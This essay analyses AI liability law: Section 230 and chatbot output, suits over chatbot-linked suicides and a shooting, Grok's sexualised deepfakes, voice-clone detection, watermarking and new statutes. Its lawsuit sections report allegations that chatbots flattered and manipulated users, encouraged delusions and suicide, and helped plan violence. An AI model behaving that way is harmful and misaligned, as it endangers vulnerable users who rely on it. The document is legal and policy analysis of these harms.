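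James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Hendrix that the answer depends on the output. If someone asks ChatGPT to explain photosynthesis, the reply reflects thousands of existing explanations, so it resembles search. But if someone asks about scandals involving a named person, the model may invent one because such questions are usually followed by a scandal. Grimmelmann's example was an invented claim that he beats puppies. Because no source had made that claim, the model would have contributed materially to the unlawful content.

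This is more convincing than either Farid's blanket rule or Miers's, but harder to apply, because a plaintiff may not be able to find out whether a false statement came from the training data. Grimmelmann wanted courts to work through many such cases quickly, but acknowledged that courts learn little when Section 230 ends a suit before anyone examines the facts. He thought companies would release models less hastily if they worried more about lawsuits, and he did not fear that liability would stop AI development.

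### What courts have decided about AI output

The clearest American ruling came in *Bouck v. Meta*, in which investors said that advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had drawn them into a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock. They alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had used AI to generate some of the ads' text and images. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that the tool needed "inspiration from the scammers" but that the language was "still the creation of Meta", as quoted in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026). The case closely resembles the situation Farid described in 2023, and the ruling contradicts Miers's view that the prompt makes the user the source.

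On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case about the same kind of fraud. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements, but he held that Section 230 shielded Meta from liability for amplifying content the scammers had made. The two rulings suggest that a plaintiff has a better chance against a company that generates content than against one that recommends it.

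The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost. In June 2026 Seeborg ruled that if Meta had helped write the false statements, their case was about misleading investors, and a 1998 federal law prevented them from bringing it under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) pointed out that the March ruling was also limited, because the judge in that ruling took the allegations as true and made no findings about what Meta's tool had done, and the ruling did not bind other courts.

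Platforms may still be protected when they use AI in other ways. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the same federal district court held that a platform does not lose Section 230 immunity by using generative AI to moderate posts, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. But Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* noted in 2026 that no court had explicitly extended that immunity to generative AI's output.

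A company can win without it, as OpenAI did in a Georgia court in May 2025. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court held that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's work to reduce such errors showed it had not been negligent. That defence would be less useful in a case about suicide, where the danger does not depend on the user believing something false.

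In Germany, the Regional Court of Munich took a stricter view after Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, wrongly linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. The court issued a temporary injunction, treating the summaries as Google's own content because the AI had made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources (Techdirt). The order is interim, concerns search summaries, and comes from a legal system without Section 230, so it is no precedent for American chatbot cases. But it shows how weak the comparison with search becomes when even a search engine's summary contains claims found in none of its sources.

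### Chatbots as products

Companies have two further defences that do not depend on Section 230: that a chatbot's words are protected speech, and that they are not a product. Courts have been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In a leading example, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and become so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit would not let them sue the publisher under product liability law. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

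A claim that a chatbot expressed a dangerous idea resembles the mushroom case, while a claim that it lacked age checks, or continued a conversation about suicide when it should have stopped, concerns how the tool works.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested these defences. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot before he died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued the app's maker and Google, alleging that the chatbot's human-like design and lack of safeguards had contributed to his decline (AI Frontiers, *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, 2025). Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred the claims.

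In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and she treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In July she refused to let the companies appeal immediately (George Mason University, 2026). The parties settled in early 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. The companies had not based their motion to dismiss on Section 230. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, therefore overstates the position in writing that "Courts rejected Section 230 for chatbots".

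The speech question remains open. EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, urged higher courts to consider users' right to receive information from chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*. This argument lets a company invoke the First Amendment without calling a chatbot's words its own. A company that did call them its own would struggle to claim that a third party had supplied them, as TikTok found in the *Anderson* case. This dilemma is more serious than the one Farid drew from copyright.

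### The suits against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI and Altman over their son's suicide. Seven more suits followed in California that November. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Proving that such warnings existed would help the plaintiffs show that the harm was foreseeable.

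State governments then began to sue as well. Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker early in 2026, in what Bloomberg Government called the first state action against an AI chatbot (*Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, 2026). Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June and is also seeking to hold Altman personally liable, according to the complaint. In September a federal judge sent that case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

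On 14 October 2026 eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims, particularly to parents, that its products were safe. They allege that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make people dependent, and collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In the same week, private plaintiffs filed four suits in San Francisco over alleged harms from OpenAI's products, and a proposed class action over children's data.

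All of the October claims are still allegations. The states' main claim, deception, does not depend on the question Farid raised. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe, that statement was OpenAI's own, whoever counts as the source of the chatbot's answers. The states could win on that claim without any court deciding how Section 230 applies to AI output.

A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University comes closer to Farid's example of a chatbot that persuades someone to harm another person. A widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October the widow responded that the First Amendment does not protect the company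 (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Even if the judge accepts that ChatGPT's answers are OpenAI's content, the widow must still show that the company should have foreseen the danger and that its conduct helped cause the death.

### Two bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023. It would have removed immunity from civil claims and criminal charges when the underlying conduct involved a service using or providing generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a full vote that December, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

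If Farid is right about the existing law, Hawley's bill would mainly have removed doubt about it. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that Hawley proposed the bill because courts tend to extend Section 230 as far as they can. But its wording went further than Farid's argument. A site that used AI to accurately translate a user's libellous post might have lost protection for the libel, even though the user wrote it.

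The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm, according to Product Law Perspective. Plaintiffs would no longer have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product, though they would still have to prove that it caused the injury. As introduced, the bill would make developers liable for careless design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or supplying an unreasonably dangerous system. A business that deploys someone else's system could be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused it. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress enacts it before then.

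## Voice and image generators released without safeguards, and the duties Farid proposes, 2022–2026

The AI LEAD Act would declare AI systems to be products, so courts would need a standard for judging whether one was carefully made. For image generators, Farid compared two releases from 2022. He told Hendrix in March 2023 that OpenAI had put "pretty good guardrails" on DALL-E. Users could not make sexually explicit pictures or pictures of recognisable people such as Joe Biden, and OpenAI adjusted its policy as it saw people abuse the tool. Stability AI, whose attitude Farid paraphrased as "Do whatever you want," then released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model, which anyone could download, run and alter.

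That was a little unfair, because Stable Diffusion did come with classifiers meant to catch prohibited images. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) describes a suit over AI-generated CSAM that now names Stability AI as a defendant. The plaintiffs allege that developers who built on the model did not have to use the classifiers, that the model's training data contained explicit material, and that Stability AI later rolled back stronger protections because users complained. The last allegation could matter most, because a company that has already built a safer version can hardly argue that no safer design was feasible.

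Farid concluded that protection is only as good as the least careful developer makes it, because someone refused by DALL-E can use Stable Diffusion instead. He expected voluntary principles to fail for the same reason. He argued that no industry with billions at stake slows itself down, so the rules have to come from outside. He was already worried about voice cloning too. ElevenLabs could clone a voice from 60 seconds of audio, and scammers were phoning people in the voices of their relatives. He said a company in that business should "own" the results, ethically and legally.

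### Grok and the least careful developer

The most notorious case of AI-generated sexual images came from Grok, which xAI runs on its own servers, and not from an open-weight model. On Christmas Eve 2025 Elon Musk announced that Grok could edit images. Riana Pfefferkorn's *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* describes how users of his social network X were soon asking it to alter photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images in about ten days, including some 23,000 of children. Virginia cites the estimate in a lawsuit, according to *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026). Not all sexualised images are illegal, however, and Pfefferkorn allowed that many of Grok's might be lawful.

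The evidence that xAI could have foreseen the harm is strong. Gizmodo reported that RAINN, an anti-sexual-violence organisation, had warned the previous August that people could use Grok to make non-consensual nudes. xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed*, committed it to identifying risks including CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. This supports Farid's low opinion of voluntary promises, although the EU's AI Office can investigate on the basis of those commitments.

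It is less clear whether xAI could have prevented the harm. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that, three weeks after the launch, xAI announced it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing. Lawfare noted that the limits came two weeks after the controversy began and that some users could still generate such images. In June, WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on the service, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Rival tools such as ChatGPT blocked similar requests at once, as InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) relayed, and Canada's privacy commissioner had yet to see evidence that xAI's new limits worked. Pfefferkorn told PBS that effective safeguards are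 very difficult to build, even for a company acting in good faith, because users find creative ways round them. She is right that no company could stop everything, but a plaintiff in a negligence case has to show only that a reasonable precaution would have prevented a particular injury.

The episode also qualifies Farid's remark about the weakest link. Stable Diffusion had been available for more than three years, but the flood came when a popular social network offered the same ability in replies to posts. Safeguards on a widely used service can therefore prevent much harm, even if determined people can use other tools.

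On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also alleges that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Virginia claims that SpaceX saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in allowing the images at issue (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). In an earlier suit, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, used the language of product liability, calling Grok "unreasonably dangerous as designed" (quoted in ABA Journal). No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

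xAI blames users, such as the man it sued in July over sexualised images of adults and children, a case that Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. It stresses that Grok refused him repeatedly. If so, his persistence weakens a claim based on his conduct, but not one based on the many requests that Grok granted at once. Tech Policy Press pointed to another difference between Grok and a neutral tool such as Photoshop: Grok published its pictures directly on a social network.

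In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid discusses "nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs. He argues that the output is the company's own, as with ChatGPT. That point also applies to Grok, though he was not discussing it. Asked what single change would protect people fastest, he replied, "First I'd create liability."

### Can people recognise a cloned voice?

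In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that played a fake recording of Joe Biden telling them not to vote in the state's primary. A magician had made the recording with ElevenLabs' software for $150. Regulators fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million and the telephone company $1 million, but did not fine ElevenLabs.

Farid and two Berkeley colleagues then used the same company's software to clone the voices of 220 people. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) ran two experiments:

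- **Identity.** They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for two people with similar voices.
- **Naturalness.** They asked another 300 listeners to judge whether single clips were real or AI-generated. Listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, when guessing would have scored 50%.

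Even people who were listening for fakes accepted about four clones in ten. Most clips lasted only a few seconds, and listeners did better with longer ones. They also didn't know the speakers. A mother might notice a flaw in a clone of her son's voice that a stranger would miss, although a frightened person may listen less carefully than the participants did. The experiments don't measure how often cloning leads to fraud, but given their results, a cloning company would find it hard to argue that it expected listeners to notice.

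### Detection and Farid's commercial stake in it

Forensic software can do better than human listeners, but it usually examines a recording after the fact. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) reports that Farid told students, "Within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over", and that he had begun to fail his own tests. He said in Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) that some deepfakes now evade tools he created. The people who receive fakes can't check them in time, which is a good reason to put duties on the companies that make generators.

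Farid also has a financial interest in the subject. He co-founded GetReal, which sells deepfake detection, as Maiberg (2026) noted in *The Future of Deepfakes and the Decline of Reality (With Hany Farid)*, an interview for the news site 404 Media. In the voice paper, he declared that he was also its chief science officer. One of GetReal's products analyses video calls on Zoom and Teams, and fear of deepfakes helps to sell it.

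That is a reason to want independent support for claims such as his estimate, in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, that half of widely viewed internet content is fake. The estimate adds little to the case for liability, because much fake content harms nobody. His main proposals don't obviously benefit GetReal. Reliable watermarks would make some of its work unnecessary, although companies afraid of lawsuits might buy more detection. The team published the audio and anonymised listener data from its voice experiments, so other researchers can check the results.

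### What a consent check is worth

A voice-cloning company can also act before a fake exists, by checking that the speaker has agreed to have their voice copied. In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, compared six voice-cloning services. Four of them, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, had no technical way to ensure that the speaker had consented. Descript and Resemble AI had stronger but fallible checks. In a design-defect case, the comparison would help a plaintiff show that a reasonable alternative was already on the market.

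Learned Hand's test weighs the cost of a precaution, such as a consent check, against the loss it would prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's customers clone 100,000 voices a year and a consent check costs $2 per voice, or $200,000 in total. Without the check, criminals use one voice in 2,000 for a successful fraud. Victims of these 50 frauds lose an average of $12,000 per fraud, or $600,000 in total. If the check prevents 60% of the frauds, it prevents 30 of them and saves victims $360,000. This is more than the check costs, so a reasonable company would adopt it.

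If two-thirds of the fraudsters stopped by the check move to a rival service without one, the check prevents only 10 frauds, worth $120,000, and no longer justifies its cost. Any company with a careless competitor could then use Farid's point about the weakest link to defend not having a check. A duty on every service would remove much of that defence, which is a better argument for outside rules than Farid's general distrust of industry.

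The same figures matter for causation, because a victim must prove that the check would probably have prevented her own loss. If it prevents 30 frauds out of 50, it would probably have prevented hers. If it prevents only 10, she needs evidence about the particular fraudster.

The company will also argue that the fraudster's crime caused the loss. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, but generally not when the precaution should have guarded against that crime. A consent check is mainly meant to prevent impersonation, so the victim would have a good reply. A jury might still assign most of the fault to the fraudster, who often can't be found or has no money. In some states the company would then pay only its own share. In *Deepfake Liability*, Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) argue for shifting responsibility to the companies that develop and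 deploy the technology.

### Watermarks, fingerprints, accounts and provenance records

In 2023 Farid proposed three duties for companies that generate content, and a separate system for authenticating genuine recordings.

Farid wants companies to put watermarks in everything their systems produce. A watermark is a signal that people do not notice but software can read, so a telephone app could in principle warn someone during a scam call. He called watermarks "speed bumps" and accepted that they are no guarantee. Barrington and colleagues added that scammers would move to services that did not use them. A watermark also does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, because the picture can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake.

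The company should also compute a fingerprint of each output on its own servers and store it. If the police later find a suspicious recording, the company can check whether its system made it. This avoids a weakness Farid sees in using PhotoDNA's method against AI-generated intimate images. He told Scientific American that a service that blocks one known image cannot keep up when someone can make 100 more in 30 seconds. A generator that fingerprints its own output would record all 100 as it made them. But a match shows only where an image came from, not whether it is abusive, and other services can use the fingerprints only if the company shares them.

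Farid would then tie each output to an account with an email address and perhaps a telephone number. X took a similar step in January 2026, when it restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. It said this would help ensure that abusers "can be held accountable" (statement reproduced in Mind Matters, 2026). In its suit against a user, xAI reported 52,222 account suspensions, 73,604 reports to NCMEC and at least 244 arrests in 2026, according to Deepfake Watch. Those figures suggest that accounts help the police find offenders, but they aren't evidence that accounts deter people. xAI also says the man it sued had registered under false identities.

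Farid sits on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Microsoft, Adobe, Sony and the BBC. Its standard lets a camera or program attach a cryptographically signed record of where, when and how someone made a piece of media. If a politician dismisses a genuine recording as a deepfake, the record is evidence against the denial. But most genuine recordings still have no such record, so a missing record does not show that a recording is fake. The standard also cannot stop a cloned voice from fooling someone on the phone.

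### Models that nobody can recall

Fingerprints and accounts work only when the company runs the model itself. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot see what they make, require them to register, ensure that altered copies keep adding a watermark, or recall the copies. Farid conceded in 2023 that much of this technology was already "out in the ether".

A court could still award damages for a careless release. It would look at what the developer controlled, such as the training data, the testing and the decision to publish the model. The developer would reply that somebody else had altered its product, which is a serious defence but a weaker one if the developer could foresee the alteration. The risk of such suits might also discourage researchers who publish models for good reasons.

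More recently, Farid told Scientific American that he wants to "go upstream". He would put pressure on the couple of dozen companies that host abusive material, on Apple's and Google's app stores, and on payment firms such as Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. This could hurt a nudify business even if the model behind it is free, but it would not stop a person who runs a model at home and sells nothing. Payment firms may also cut off lawful adult businesses to be safe, much as Craigslist closed its personal ads after FOSTA.

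### Satire, anonymity and other lawful uses

DALL-E's early ban on pictures of recognisable people also ruled out political satire. OpenAI was free to make that choice, but the First Amendment would constrain a legislature that imposed the same ban. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, finding that one violated the First Amendment and that Section 230 barred the other. The challengers included a man who had posted a parody of Kamala Harris with an AI-generated voice.

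Noah Feldman (2026), in *Grok's digital fakes of real people are criminal assault*, argues that Congress could ban fake images made from anyone's photograph, because the common law has long given people some control over their likeness. That control has exceptions for parody and commentary, and a ban would probably need them too. The duties Farid proposes are easier to defend than a ban, because marking a satirical video or storing its fingerprint does not prevent anyone from publishing it, and a consent check can allow for parody.

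His account requirement is harder to reconcile with free speech. A dissident who mocks a dictator, or an employee who mocks a boss, may not want a company to keep a record linking the joke to a phone number. The company could promise to disclose the record only under a court order, but hackers and hostile governments might still obtain it. The Supreme Court has also protected anonymous political speech, so a law requiring registration would be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than a company's own policy.

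Mike Masnick objected in August 2026 that marking rules burden lawful users. For example, someone who uses AI to clean up a noisy interview may not want a label that makes listeners suspect the recording is fake. Exempting minor edits would address much of this concern, but regulators would have to decide which edits are minor.

### What the law now requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to Farid's watermark proposal. Under Article 50, companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. This duty does not cover standard editing. Businesses that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, though for evidently satirical or artistic work, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough. The Act exempts many open-source systems from other rules, but not from Article 50. These duties began to apply on 2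 August 2026, though EU negotiators had agreed in May to give generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks.

American federal law deals mainly with intimate images. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish them without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Farid worked on early versions of the Act with Mary Anne Franks and Danielle Citron, but told Scientific American that it had become "a terrible law". He said that it does not hold the makers of nudify apps accountable, and that 48 hours is far too long when most of the damage happens in the first 90 seconds. Removal after two days still helps a victim whose pictures might otherwise circulate for years, but his first criticism is sound, because the Act punishes people who publish the images and not those who supply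 the tools. He also complained that people will use the Act as a weapon because it has no penalty for false reports. McSherry had warned the House of a similar danger in 2019.

In January 2026, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, according to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design*. By then, 48 states had some law against sexual deepfakes of real people, according to Semafor.

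Two states go further in regulating the tools. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 allows suits against distributors of software whose main purpose is to reproduce a person's voice or likeness without permission. A general-purpose cloning service could argue that this is not its main purpose. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires the largest providers of image, video and audio generators to embed hidden disclosures in their output and offer a free tool for detecting it. From January 2027, websites that host generative models for download may not knowingly offer models that don't embed these disclosures. That rule applies Farid's upstream approach to open-weight models, but it doesn't cover copies that people have already downloaded.
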